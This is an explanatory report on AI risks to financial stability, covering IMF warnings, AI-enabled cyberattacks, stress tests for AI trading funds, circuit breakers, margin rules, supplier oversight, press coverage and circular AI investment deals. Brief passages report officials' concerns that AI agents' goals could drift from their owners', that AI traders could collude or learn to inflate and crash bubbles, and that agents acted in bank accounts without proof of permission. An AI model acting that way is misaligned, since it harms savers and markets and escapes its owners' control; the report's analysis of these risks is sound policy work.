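The June note cites figures from CrowdStrike, which sells protection against cyberattacks, as evidence that attacks are speeding up. CrowdStrike reported that activity by attackers using AI rose 89 percent between 2024 and 2025, and that the average time intruders took to spread beyond the first computer they entered fell to 29 minutes. Adrian and colleagues call this a 65 percent reduction, but the previous year's average was 48 minutes, so the time fell by about 40 percent, while the speed rose by 65 percent. The average doesn't separate the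 effect of AI from that of better tools or more experienced criminals.

The note also says that the time between a flaw's disclosure and its first known use in an attack has shortened markedly. That measure covers only the small minority of disclosed flaws that attackers eventually used.

In May the IMF named two factors that limited the danger. The most capable AI models were not widely available, and closed, specialized financial software was harder for attackers to target than open-source programs. The IMF expected both protections to erode quickly. Limited access has already weakened as a protection, since Anthropic released a model of the same class for general use in June, with safeguards against misuse. Specialized software, meanwhile, often comes from small suppliers that are slow to release patches. Adrian and colleagues see this as a particular problem in emerging and developing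 economies, where banks also tend to have fewer security staff.

AI can also help defenders detect unusual activity, isolate infected systems and find flaws in software before release. Concentration is useful here, because a cloud company that repairs a flaw in its own systems can protect all its customers on the same day. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave selected organizations access to Mythos so that they could look for flaws and fix them. But the June note warns that the best defensive tools may stay with a few firms and countries. Banks without these tools still run much of the same software as banks that have them.

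### From a stopped payment to a forced sale

A cyberattack can become a financial crisis only if the damage spreads beyond the banks that attackers reach. The IMF says an attack that hits several institutions at once could lead to payment disruptions, cash shortages and forced sales, but it doesn't estimate how likely that is.

A cyberattack on some banks can harm others most directly through payments, because banks rely on the money they receive during the day to make their own payments. Suppose a bank starts the day with $2 billion in its account at the central bank. It expects to receive $500 million from each of 20 other banks and to pay out the same total, $10 billion. If an attack stops one of the 20 from sending money, the bank can cover the missing $500 million from its account. If the attack stops five, the bank is missing $2.5 billion and needs $500 million more than its account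 holds.

The bank could delay its own payments, but that would pass the shortage on to others. It could try to borrow, but lenders might refuse because they couldn't tell which banks the attackers had reached. Otherwise it would have to sell assets. If many banks sold at once, leveraged funds might have to sell too.

The June note warns that AI-generated disinformation could increase volatility and herding in a market already under stress. In the experiment by Ross and colleagues, identical false comments made AI traders badly misprice an asset.

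A central bank can break this chain by lending to banks that are short of cash. In November 1985, a software fault stopped the Bank of New York from delivering government bonds to buyers and collecting payment, but it still had to pay for the bonds it received. The Federal Reserve lent it more than $20 billion overnight, and the problem did not become a wider crisis.

Cyberattacks have so far caused only mild funding problems. The IMF's April 2024 *Global Financial Stability Report* found modest but fairly persistent withdrawals of deposits from smaller US banks after attacks, and no major bank run. But those attacks mostly hit one bank at a time, so depositors could move their money to another. They would have fewer places to move it if an attack disabled many banks at once.

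Central banks' payment systems can fail too. Adrian and colleagues cite a 2023 fault at the Bank of England and a February 2025 outage in the euro area's TARGET system as evidence that operational problems can spread to core markets. Neither was a cyberattack. The note advises central banks to plan how to provide emergency cash during a cyberattack.

Few countries have a good substitute if electronic payments stop altogether. In a survey of 25 central banks, 92 percent said offline payment options were unavailable or limited (Tronco 2026, *Central banks call a 24-hour payments outage a 'critical or significant' threat*). Emergency loans would be of limited help in such an outage, because even a bank with plenty of cash couldn't pay anyone until the systems were working again.

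## The safeguards the IMF asked for and where they stand

Unlike emergency loans, most of the safeguards Adrian requested in July would act before a crisis begins. They would show the authorities where AI could make many firms sell, stop lending or lose service at the same time. In his August 2026 article for International Banker, *AI Is Transforming Finance. Can We Keep the Financial System Safe?*, Adrian wrote that the key question had shifted from whether individual firms could use AI safely to whether the whole system would stay resilient. By late 2026 the authorities had made the most progress on technology suppliers and cyberattacks, and the least on AI trading.

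### Watching AI-driven trading

To monitor AI-driven strategies, a supervisor needs to know which firms run them, how much money they control and how they trade when prices fall. Existing records contain only some of this information. In the EU, firms' reports of their share trades include a code for any algorithm that chose or carried out the trade. In the United States, a trader that deals in at least 2 million shares, or $20 million worth, in a day must register with the SEC, and brokers attach its identification number to its trades. A supervisor could learn from these records that 40 algorithms sold at 14:31, but not that 30 of them took their signals from the same language model.

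The IMF's 2024 chapter recommended that large traders, including hedge funds, identify themselves and disclose relevant information about AI. In July Adrian asked for better data on AI adoption, firms' dependence on particular models and their market exposures. The authorities still rely mainly on surveys, which can show that agents are spreading but not how they would trade. One such survey, in 2026, drew responses from 196 UK firms.

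The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulation among the major economies, said in November 2024 that scarce data made AI risks hard to monitor and that authorities had an "even more limited view" of lightly regulated firms (quoted in Money and Banking's *On AI and Financial Stability*, 2024). In October 2025 it suggested indicators that national authorities could track, and found that most authorities were at an early stage of monitoring. The FSB cannot force its members to collect the data.

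Some of the delay has little to do with AI. Yicai reported that current and former central bankers at a Shanghai conference in October 2026 called progress in closing data gaps on hedge funds and other non-banks disappointing. Donald Kohn, a former vice chair of the Federal Reserve, said that power over these firms is spread across many agencies and is politically sensitive, especially in the United States. Adding questions about AI to regulatory forms won't produce data on any hedge fund that doesn't have to file them.

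### Mapping positions and suppliers

A map of correlated positions could start with what funds own. Suppose fund A has 60 percent of its money in bank shares and 40 percent in technology, while fund B has 30 percent in banks, 50 percent in technology and 20 percent in energy. Both have at least 30 percent in banks and 40 percent in technology, so their holdings overlap by 70 percent. A computer could compare all 499,500 pairs among 1,000 funds in moments.

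Up-to-date data are harder to get. Large US investment managers publish their shareholdings only once a quarter, and a hedge fund that traded as much as the AI-driven ETFs in the 2024 chapter would replace its whole portfolio about three times between reports. The map would also need to record which models, data vendors and lenders each fund uses, and compare the funds' orders on past days of market stress, because funds that hold none of the same shares might still sell at the same time.

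Supplier mapping is further along. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires banks, insurers, funds and exchanges to keep a register of their contracts with technology suppliers, including the main subcontractors behind important services. Firms send these registers to their supervisors, who can combine them to find suppliers that many firms share. This is close to the risk map the 2024 chapter called for.

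The EU's original list of service types had no separate entry for AI models. A bank that buys fraud checks from a company using someone else's language model might record the company and its cloud host but not the model. No authority appears to have published a market-wide map of which firms depend on the same models.

Adrian also wants more transparency about how firms use key models. Since 2024 UK supervisors have expected large banks to keep an inventory of their models that records each one's purpose and limits. The EU's AI Act classes scoring people's creditworthiness as high-risk and so requires documentation and human oversight, but it doesn't list trading as high-risk. Hedge funds' trading models, which are central to the July argument, are subject to some of the lightest requirements.

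### A stress test for AI funds

An ordinary bank stress test starts with a fixed scenario, such as a 30 percent fall in share prices, and estimates each bank's losses. Adrian is concerned that funds' reactions would make the fall bigger. A test that met his request would start with a small shock and simulate how the funds' trades add to it.

The supervisor would need each fund's holdings, debts, spare cash and risk limits, along with the model it uses and how often its program can trade. It would also need to know how much selling the market could absorb on a bad day. Ideally, each fund would then connect its real trading program to a simulated market. If funds refused, the supervisor could send them all the same prices and news and collect the orders their programs would have placed. It would add up the orders, calculate a new price and send that back, repeating the process until the selling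 stopped or enough buyers arrived.

Suppose $800 million of selling lowers the market by 1 percent. For every 1 percent fall, leveraged funds sell $400 million, as in the earlier example. AI funds add $80 million of net selling if their models vary, because some buy while others sell, and $320 million if their models are alike. Each 1 percent fall then causes a further fall of 0.6 percent with varied models or 0.9 percent with similar ones. The first shock is a 2 percent fall, and slower investors take ten minutes to decide to buy, after which they absorb all further selling.

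| AI funds' models | Fall if programs react every five minutes | Fall if programs react every minute |
|---|---|---|
| Varied | 3.9% | 5.0% |
| Similar | 5.4% | 13.7% |

Faster reactions deepen the fall by about one percentage point when the models differ and by more than eight when they are alike, so a test that changed only speed or only similarity would miss most of the danger.

The results should also show which funds run out of cash and which banks have lent to them. The supervisor could estimate how much one shared model contributed by replacing it and running the test again. Choosing realistic selling rates is the hard part, because a small change near the top of the range changes the results a lot. Supervisors would do better to publish a range of outcomes than a single figure.

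The Bank of England has run the closest exercise with real firms, though it didn't focus on AI. In its system-wide exploratory scenario of 2023 and 2024, about 50 banks, insurers, funds and other firms described how they would respond to a ten-day market shock, then answered again after learning how others had reacted. The Bank found that their combined actions made the shock worse. But staff took weeks to write their answers, so the method can't capture programs that react to each other every minute. Breeden said at Sintra that AI should transform how central banks do this work.

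The Bank, Germany's Bundesbank and the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) are experimenting with a faster method. In BIS's *Project Logos* (2026), launched in June, they are building a simulated market to compare portfolio managers based on language models with managers that follow fixed rules. According to a BIS summary, the project's aims include finding what makes the managers act alike, whether stress strengthens this tendency, and which interventions change their behavior. The simulated managers don't have any real fund's positions or debts. No authority appears to have published a test that combines real exposures with interacting AI programs.

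### What a trading halt can stop

The 2024 chapter recommended that authorities and exchanges check whether their circuit breakers still suited a market with AI trading, but the July post doesn't mention them. Adrian may have left them out because exchanges and markets regulators, rather than central banks, usually set the rules for trading halts.

Before 3:25 p.m., US exchanges stop all share trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7 percent below the previous day's close, and again if the fall reaches 13 percent. A 20 percent fall ends trading for the day, whatever the time.

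In the worst case in the table above, prices would be down 7 percent in the fourth minute, which would trigger the halt. The slower investors would be ready to buy by the time it ended, so the fall might stop near 7 percent instead of 13.7 percent. If they needed an hour to respond, trading would resume without them and the selling could continue. The halt would make no difference in the other three cases, because prices never fall 7 percent. To recalibrate a circuit breaker for AI, an exchange would have to compare how fast programs can sell with how long other investors need to respond.

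A lower threshold would act sooner, but it can also encourage people to sell before trading stops. In January 2016 China began halting trading for 15 minutes after a 5 percent fall and for the rest of the day after a 7 percent fall. The market closed early on the first day and again three days later, the second time after less than half an hour. Regulators then suspended the system. The 2024 chapter warns that badly designed circuit breakers can make volatility worse.

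Trading halts don't remove the bad news behind a sell-off. US stock trading halted on four days in March 2020, as the pandemic spread, and on three of them the S&P 500 closed down by more than the 7 percent that had triggered the halt. The halts may still have prevented a more disorderly fall, but closing prices aren't enough to tell.

A fund that owes its lender cash still has to pay when share trading is halted. It may sell bonds instead of shares, which would spread the fall to another market. Many bonds trade "over the counter", through separate deals with banks, so no exchange can pause all trading in them. Adrian said at Sintra that circuit breakers and kill switches might work less well in private and fragmented markets. The 2024 chapter recommended preparing other measures for over-the-counter markets, including more detailed trade data, incentives for market makers and central bank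 support in a shock.

Breeden said the authorities should explore whether they need similar guardrails to limit or stop trading across a whole market "if faulty AI models cause market meltdown". A switch that stopped only AI programs would let people keep trading, but exchanges would have to know which orders came from AI, and they might shut out programs buying at low prices along with those selling. Brunnermeier's objection that nobody may be able to take over the programs' essential work also applies.

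In December 2025, scientific advisers to the European Systemic Risk Board, which monitors risks to the EU's financial system as a whole, included stronger circuit breakers in their proposals for AI (ESRB, 2025). No major exchange appears to have changed its circuit-breaker thresholds because of AI, and the US thresholds date from 2013.

### Smaller surprises from margin

In its 2024 chapter, the IMF also asked for a review of margin, the cash or securities that traders hand over to cover losses. Initial margin covers losses that might occur while a clearinghouse or lender closes a failed trader's position, and variation margin covers those that have already happened. Adrian didn't mention the review in July.

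Suppose a fund holds $1 billion of share futures, daily volatility is 1 percent, and the clearinghouse wants to cover 99 percent of two-day losses. It asks for:

initial margin = 2.33 × 1% × √2 × $1 billion ≈ $33 million

The market then falls 5 percent, and the clearinghouse's estimate of volatility doubles. The fund owes $50 million of variation margin and another $33 million of initial margin, probably within a day. If it has only $60 million in cash, it has to sell assets. A clearinghouse that used AI to update its volatility estimates faster could demand the money sooner.

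The clearinghouse can reduce the second demand by never assuming volatility below 1.5 percent. Initial margin then starts at $49 million and rises by only about $16 million in the crash. The fund still pays $116 million in total, but it raises some of the money in calm times, when it could easily take a smaller position instead. The drawback is that the fund ties up more cash on ordinary days.

EU clearinghouses already have to use such a method, for example a floor based on ten years of data. International regulators have also proposed ways to make margin calls more predictable. Their proposals followed a review of March 2020, when variation margin calls peaked at about $140 billion in a day. The regulators were responding to the pandemic and later swings in energy prices, but the same changes would help in a crash that AI made worse.

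Klaas Knot, a former head of the Dutch central bank, said at the Shanghai conference that hedge funds borrow without posting any initial margin in 50 to 70 percent of their government bond trades, according to Yicai. A 2 percent margin would limit a fund to $50 of bonds for each dollar of its own, while zero margin sets no such limit. If lenders suddenly ask for margin in a crisis, funds that have never needed that cash may have to sell bonds to get it.

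### Minimum standards for suppliers

Adrian wrote in July that several authorities, including the ECB and the Bank of England, had extended their resilience rules to critical suppliers such as AI and cloud companies. The legal powers exist, but the authorities have used them mainly on cloud, software and data companies.

Under DORA, the EU's three financial supervisory authorities decide which suppliers are critical and oversee them directly. Their first list, from November 2025, had 19 companies. It included Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud businesses and the data companies Bloomberg and LSEG, but no specialist AI developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic. The authorities can demand documents, inspect sites and recommend changes. If a supplier withholds information, they can fine it up to 1 percent of its average daily worldwide revenue for each day of delay, for up to six months.

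The supplier doesn't have to follow their recommendations. National supervisors can, as a last resort, order banks to stop using the supplier, but that threat is weak if the banks would need years to switch to another one.

In the UK, the Treasury can designate a supplier as critical if its failure could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. The supplier must then test its services against severe disruption, report serious incidents and set the maximum disruption its customers could tolerate. Regulators can also give it direct orders. Their rules took effect in January 2025, and oversight of the largest cloud companies began in July 2026. The outage in Google's London region came about three months later, too soon to judge the regime.

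A minimum standard might require a cloud company to keep enough spare capacity to cover an outage like that one. In the earlier example, three zones that were each 80 percent full could not cover the loss of one. For two zones to take over all the work of a third, each can be at most two-thirds full. The company would need a fifth more capacity for the same work, 360 units instead of 300, and would probably pass much of the cost on to its customers.

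Adrian also wants contingency plans for outages that hit many firms together. Supervisors would have to compare the banks' plans, because a plan that works for one bank may fail if 20 others have chosen the same backup. The 2024 chapter asked authorities to define critical suppliers broadly enough to include widely used AI models. Until authorities designate the developer of such a model as a critical supplier, they depend largely on banks and cloud companies to check the model.

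### Rehearsing a cyberattack

Adrian's requests on cyberattacks are the closest to existing practice. He wants higher expectations of firms, system-wide exercises that include AI-enabled attacks, more information sharing, and investment in defensive AI. In 2024 the ECB asked 109 banks how they would recover if an attack corrupted the databases of their main systems. That tested each bank's own plan. A joint exercise could also reveal conflicts between plans, for instance if ten banks all expected help from the same security company at the same time.

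AI would change the timing of such an exercise, because attackers might strike while many banks were still testing a software fix. Breeden wants authorities to assume that disruption at several firms at once has become more likely. The Bank of England has a stress test for cyber and operational resilience and a group in which firms and officials coordinate their response. In May, it joined the Financial Conduct Authority and the Treasury in telling firms how to prepare for attacks that use the most advanced AI.

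Breeden also raised the possibility of bigger changes. Key firms might need a completely separate backup system, or the ability to rebuild their main systems quickly on empty machines. One bank might take over another's basic services during an attack, an idea she linked to Ukraine's Power Banking program of 2022. This works only if the second bank can still read the first bank's records and doesn't have the same fault.

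Adrian notes that Japanese authorities have worked with major institutions on AI-driven cyber risks. In June 2026 the leaders of the G7, a group of seven large advanced economies, asked their cyber experts to share more information and identify best practices. Andrew Bailey, the Bank of England's governor, told the larger G20 group that the risks from advanced AI "will not respect national borders" (Fitzgerald, 2026, *New AI models pose risk to global financial system*). Neither the G7's request nor Bailey's warning obliges any country to open its exercises to others.

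### What other authorities concluded

The UK authorities have moved furthest in public. In January 2026, Parliament's Treasury Committee said that the "wait-and-see approach" of the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority exposed the public to potential serious harm. The two authorities agreed in April to take steps in response, Computer Weekly reported. Before Breeden's speech, the Bank had insisted for years that existing frameworks were enough, according to a report carried by Euronext.

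Breeden also warned that an agent's goals might drift away from those its owner set, a danger Adrian's July post doesn't cover. She suggested studying whether the authorities could build public goals into agents' objectives. For example, an agent might subtract a penalty from its expected profit when it sold into a market with few buyers. But a fund that accepted the penalty would sell more slowly than its rivals and could lose more in a crash, so funds seem unlikely to adopt it voluntarily.

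The ECB's assessment has also developed. In the ECB article *The rise of artificial intelligence*, Leitner, Singh and colleagues (2024) said that widespread AI might increase herding, and that targeted measures might be needed if existing rules couldn't deal with the problem. By 18 November 2026, Weistroffer's special feature had identified shared AI providers as a risk to financial stability. The same week, ECB vice president Boris Vujčić warned about banks' reliance on a few technology companies, according to EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026). He also mentioned forced sales, but by funds that own AI-related assets rather than funds that trade with AI.

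Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor, made an argument similar to Adrian's on 16 November in *Some potential financial stability implications of artificial intelligence* (2026), his fourth speech in a year devoted entirely to AI. According to EconoTimes, he said that traders who rely on a small group of models trained on overlapping data could respond to news in similar ways, and that a shared flaw or manipulated data could disrupt markets more widely. Unlike Adrian in July, he also warned about collusion. He said that firms did not yet widely use generative AI for autonomous trading.

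Barr also described how AI agents that manage customers' savings could speed up a crisis. An agent could detect signs of trouble at a bank, or a better interest rate elsewhere, and move the money at once. Savers whose deposits are fully insured have little reason to flee a weak bank, but insurance wouldn't stop an agent from moving their money for a higher rate. Even without such agents, customers withdrew $42 billion from Silicon Valley Bank in one day in March 2023.

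Large banks had already found agents trying to act in customers' accounts without proof of permission. now財經's *AI丨聯儲局官員警告 智能體自動轉帳或加速銀行擠提* (2026) reported that Barr called for technical limits on what agents can do and for banks to verify consent for each action. Those safeguards would stop unauthorized transfers but would not prevent a run in which thousands of customers had authorized their agents to move money.

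*Fed's Barr warns on AI risks to financial system* (Coglianese, 2026) reports that 87 percent of contacts surveyed for the Federal Reserve's latest *Financial Stability Report* named AI as a significant risk. The worries Coglianese lists are cyberattacks, complex borrowing by AI companies and a fall in share prices if AI profits disappoint. Herding by AI traders is not among them, so the figure is poor evidence of concern about it.

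The authorities broadly agree on the dangers, but their views are not independent, because officials draw on much of the same research, and Adrian and Breeden spoke at the same forum on the same day. None of them has published a measurement of how much AI trading amplifies a market fall.

### Are new rules needed?

Existing rules cover much of what AI does. The 2024 chapter describes them as largely technology-neutral, so a firm is responsible for its AI whether it builds the system or buys it. A bank's capital absorbs a loss whether a person or a program caused it.

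Ordinary limits on borrowing could also do more than an AI rule. In the stress-test example, the leveraged funds hold five times their own money in shares and sell $400 million for every 1 percent fall. If a limit capped their holdings at twice their own money, they would sell $100 million. In the worst case, with similar models reacting every minute, the market would then fall about 4.2 percent instead of 13.7 percent. A supervisor could enforce such a limit without knowing anything about the funds' models.

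Capital and liquidity rules apply mainly to banks, and most hedge funds have no general borrowing limit. Conduct rules may not cover programs that learn to collude without any agreement. These gaps are at least as much a reason to apply existing rules more widely as to write new ones for AI.

Public disclosure has risks. A hedge fund that published its model and data sources could lose its advantage, and rivals might copy the model, which would make the market more uniform. A public map of shared suppliers would also help attackers choose a target. Confidential reports to supervisors avoid most of these risks if supervisors keep them secure. Supervisors would still need to vary their stress tests so that firms couldn't tune their programs to pass.

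Supervisors may also struggle to use what they collect. The 2024 chapter reports that 79 percent of advanced economies and 54 percent of emerging and developing ones had adopted SupTech tools in 2023, and supervisors also need specialists to run them. Firms and others that the IMF consulted in 2024 preferred guidance to strict rules because the technology was changing so quickly. Guidance suits the firms, but a detailed rule about today's models could be out of date before a small authority had trained anyone to enforce it.

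## How the press reported the warning

Few people probably learned of Adrian's requests from the news. Only three outlets appear to have covered or republished the July post: a trade publication for central bankers, a Greek news site and a New Zealand finance site. No wire service or large financial newspaper seems to have run a story about it in English, Greek, Spanish or Arabic between 23 and 31 July. News agencies send some short items only to paying subscribers, so one could have carried a brief report that isn't publicly available.

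Editors had little new to report from the post. Adrian announced no rule and gave no estimate, and the IMF analysis he mentioned probably dated from 2024. Reuters had already quoted him on AI from the Sintra forum three weeks earlier.

### Three versions of one post

Central Banking's *Central banks’ AI policies must ‘catch up’ with times* named Adrian in the headline and opened with his job at the IMF and his warning that central banks' AI policies were "behind the curve", which was the journalist's phrase. Adrian wrote "Policies need to catch up" directly after his paragraph on opacity, to introduce his requests for closer monitoring of trading strategies and better stress tests. The headline applied "catch up" to central banks' AI policies in general, which is fair because he made similar requests about suppliers and SupTech.

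Central Banking led with one of the dangers in the post, opacity, and quoted Adrian's remark that even sophisticated institutions can struggle to explain an AI strategy's behavior. Adrian also wrote that future instability may be harder to manage if policymakers fail to act early and collectively. The line under the headline urged institutions to act now because future instability "may be 'harder to manage'". It kept his "may" but not his full condition, so readers have to infer that acting would help.

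The Greek site The Paper ran its report on 24 July under a headline that translates as "IMF alarm bell to banks over systemic risks from AI, get ready". It credited the IMF but did not name Adrian in the headline or summary. The summary mentioned faster decisions and transactions, the need for transparent models, and the calls for stronger checks, better data, resilience and international cooperation. But it said AI was already creating new sources of systemic risk, whereas Adrian mostly wrote that AI "can" or "may" cause trouble.

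The headline also changed the warning's intended audience. Adrian wrote for central banks and supervisors, and some of his advice, such as mapping the suppliers that many firms share, makes little sense for an ordinary bank.

The New Zealand site interest.co.nz republished the entire post, including its qualifications. It filed the piece under opinion with Adrian's byline, but the headline began "The IMF says". The opinion label better matches the IMF's disclaimer that blog posts represent their authors' views. The headline was the calmest of the three because it listed the remedies (oversight, data and coordination) without mentioning any danger.

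Only the republished text included Adrian's view that AI's effects are "largely positive" in normal conditions and "evolutionary rather than disruptive" so far. Central Banking and The Paper left both points out of their headlines and opening summaries. News writing normally puts the danger first, but these omissions make the post seem more alarming than it is. The same summaries left out the fast-rebalancing funds and the flash crashes. Those are the most vivid parts of the post, but the evidence for them is thin, so leaving them out did readers little harm.

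A headline about AI increasing volatility and systemic risk is a reasonable paraphrase of Adrian's post, but it joins a point about trading to a point about suppliers. The word "volatility" doesn't appear in the post, though Adrian wrote of funds "amplifying swings", which means the same thing. He used the phrase "systemic risks" once, about relying too heavily on the same suppliers, and elsewhere wrote of "systemic vulnerabilities" and of shocks that become systemic.

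Headlines could also make Adrian look inconsistent. On 1 July the news service MNI published Pinol's interview with him, *Policymakers Must Not Stifle AI*, and three weeks later Central Banking ran a headline in which he demanded that policies catch up. The two positions are compatible because in July he mostly asked for monitoring, data and testing, not limits on firms' use of AI.

### Similar headlines about other warnings

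Anyone who searches for the IMF's July warning about AI and markets is more likely to find a story on another subject, such as the IMF's May post on cyberattacks. El Cronista covered the May post in *El FMI alerta que la IA podría ocasionar un shock sistémico* ("The IMF warns that AI could cause a systemic shock"), a Spanish version of a *Financial Times* story. That headline would suit the July post just as well. Dawn's *IMF warns of 'inevitable' AI cyber threats* (2026) is harder to confuse with coverage of the July post because its headline mentions cyber threats.

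The July Reuters report from Sintra is confusing because it quotes Adrian but predates his post, and because it covers two separate dangers under one subheading, "Inflating bubbles". The first is that trading programs might learn to create bubbles and then crash them. The second is the high price of AI companies' shares, which the Bank for International Settlements compared with earlier investment booms. Reuters identified Adrian only as a senior IMF official and quoted him on AI loan decisions and on attackers who look for the weakest link, but not on herding.

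The table sets the four apart.

| Date in 2026 | Occasion | Role of AI | What could start the trouble |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 May | IMF blog post on cyberattacks | A tool for attackers and defenders | An attack that hits several institutions |
| 1 July | Central bankers' forum in Sintra | Several, including trader, lender and investment | Speakers raised different dangers |
| 23 July | Adrian's blog post | Mainly a tool for financial firms | News that many programs read alike, or the failure of a shared supplier |
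| 13 October | *Global Financial Stability Report* | Mainly something investors own | Disappointing AI investment or profits |

The main overlap is cyberattacks, which Adrian covered in July and the October report named as one of its three key risks. Vamvakidis and Wu added in October that in more than 70 percent of reported cases so far in 2026, software providers had almost no time to fix a flaw before attackers exploited it. That was more than double the share in 2021.

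### The October warning about AI investments

The October report received wide coverage, unlike the July post. The IMF released it during its annual meetings in Bangkok, when many financial journalists were already following the institution. AFP, the French news agency, reported the same day that the IMF feared market turmoil from a reversal of the AI boom. Three days later, the Indian news agency IANS published *IMF warns AI boom could spark market turmoil* (2026). The story was about investment, corporate borrowing and profit expectations running ahead of real gains in productivity, though a reader who saw only the headline could easily think it was about trading programs.

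Much of the concern is about circular deals, in which a large technology company invests in an AI developer and the developer promises to buy computing services or chips from the investor. The IMF reviewed 14 publicly disclosed deals made since 2023. They involved about $300 billion of equity (ownership stakes) and $650 billion of debt, in exchange for $1.4 trillion in future revenue commitments. *IMF says $1.4tn in circular AI deals could deepen a market correction* (Stan, 2026) reports that the developers and other firms that received the money owed about $320 billion of the debt, and that a few of them accounted for most of the financing and promised revenue.

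The following example divides the totals by 100. Suppose a cloud company buys $3 billion of shares in a developer and lends it $6.5 billion, and the developer promises to buy $14 billion of computing over several years. If the developer's sales then fall short of expectations and it can pay for only half of what it ordered, the cloud company loses $7 billion of expected revenue. If its shares in the developer also fall by 60 percent and its loans lose 20 percent of their value, it loses another $3.1 billion. The cloud company takes both losses because it is both a supplier to the developer and an investor in it.

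The IMF called this "wrong-way risk", using the term roughly as banks do. Stan reported that Jason Wu, an IMF assistant director, described it as a "triple whammy", presumably because revenue, shares and debt would all be hit at once. The $1.4 trillion in the headline is the total of promised orders, not an estimate of losses. Some developers may grow fast enough to pay for everything they ordered.

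Borrowing has spread the exposure beyond these deals. Georgieva (2026) wrote in *The World Can’t Afford to Get AI Wrong* that the largest data-center operators, known as hyperscalers, accounted for 10 percent of new investment-grade bonds by October, up from less than 1 percent two years earlier. Rating agencies consider these bonds relatively safe, so pension funds and insurers buy many of them. In her severe scenario, a fall in prices cascades through indebted AI companies that depend on one another, and losses spread abroad because foreigners own many AI assets. Like Adrian, she also described a large benefit, as she thought AI might add about half a percentage point a year to global growth over the next decade.

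The remedies differ too. In October the IMF wanted limits on leverage in the AI industry and among non-bank lenders, including higher capital requirements for banks that lend to them, and caps on how much of that lending one bank can do. Those limits would help if an AI developer failed, but supervisors couldn't use them to find out whether 30 trading programs use the same model. They could with the map of models that Adrian wants, though it wouldn't show how much a developer owes. *IMF呼吁采取行动防范三大金融稳定风险* (耿 and 刘, 2026), a report for the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, kept the IMF's important qualification that its three key risks might not threaten stability by themselves but could become systemic if weaknesses in the financial system amplified them.

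The IMF's *Global Financial Stability Report, October 2026* (2026) had one chapter on hedge funds and another on tokenization (recording assets as digital tokens). None of its three chapters was mainly about AI trading, so the report was not a follow-up to the 2024 chapter on which Adrian based his claims.

Within weeks, on 5 November, the three main US indexes had their biggest one-day losses since April 2025. Xinhua reported that analysts saw the US midterm election results as the trigger and also pointed to a long build-up of excessive investment in AI. They did not list AI trading as a cause. The next day Georgieva advised central banks to allow for a slowdown in AI-driven growth and said that worries about high asset prices were affecting markets. The fall fits the October warning better than the July one, although the causes analysts gave within two days can't rule out a contribution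 from trading programs.

### How the two risks could meet

Both risks could appear in the same sell-off. Georgieva came closest to connecting them on 3 December, when she listed circular financing, high leverage, stretched valuations and herding by AI agents together as vulnerabilities, according to Yicai. She did not describe one setting off another, so the sequence that follows is an inference from the separate warnings, not an IMF scenario.

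AI trading programs could deepen a fall in the price of AI investments. Suppose a large AI developer reports sales far below its forecast. Within seconds, trading programs at many funds process the announcement, identify the cloud companies and chipmakers that were counting on its orders, and sell those companies' shares at the same time. The news alone might have justified a 5 percent fall. If each 1 percent fall causes enough selling to lower prices by another 0.5 percent, repeated selling brings the total fall to 10 percent. If the programs are so alike that each 1 percent fall leads to another 0.8 percent, the total is 25 percent.

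The fall in prices could damage the companies themselves, unlike an ordinary flash crash, in which prices can recover because the companies haven't changed. A developer worth $100 billion that needs to raise $10 billion has to give new investors about 9 percent of the company. If its value drops to $50 billion, it has to give them about 17 percent. It might raise less money and cancel some of its orders, which would reduce its suppliers' revenue and could lead trading programs to sell more.

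This second round would happen only if prices stayed low for weeks, because a crash that reversed within half an hour would hardly affect a developer that raises money once or twice a year. Forced sales by leveraged funds could help keep prices low. Stan reported that hedge funds' gross equity positions and margin loans together had grown to about 15 percent of advanced economies' annual output. Banks could also come under pressure. Vamvakidis and Wu reported that in the IMF's adverse scenario, banks holding 22 percent of global banking assets would end up with less capital than regulators require, up from 18 percent a year earlier. That scenario did not model AI trading specifically, so the figure indicates how much strain banks could take but not how likely this sequence is.

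Part of this process occurred in July, when the hedge fund Situational Awareness was forced to sell assets, but there was no sign that similar trading programs were involved.

AI investors could also slow such a fall by buying, which the three language models in Zhang's live-market test usually advised. But funds that had followed that advice would already own many of the same AI-related shares when the sell-off began, and any that had borrowed to buy them might have no cash left to buy more.
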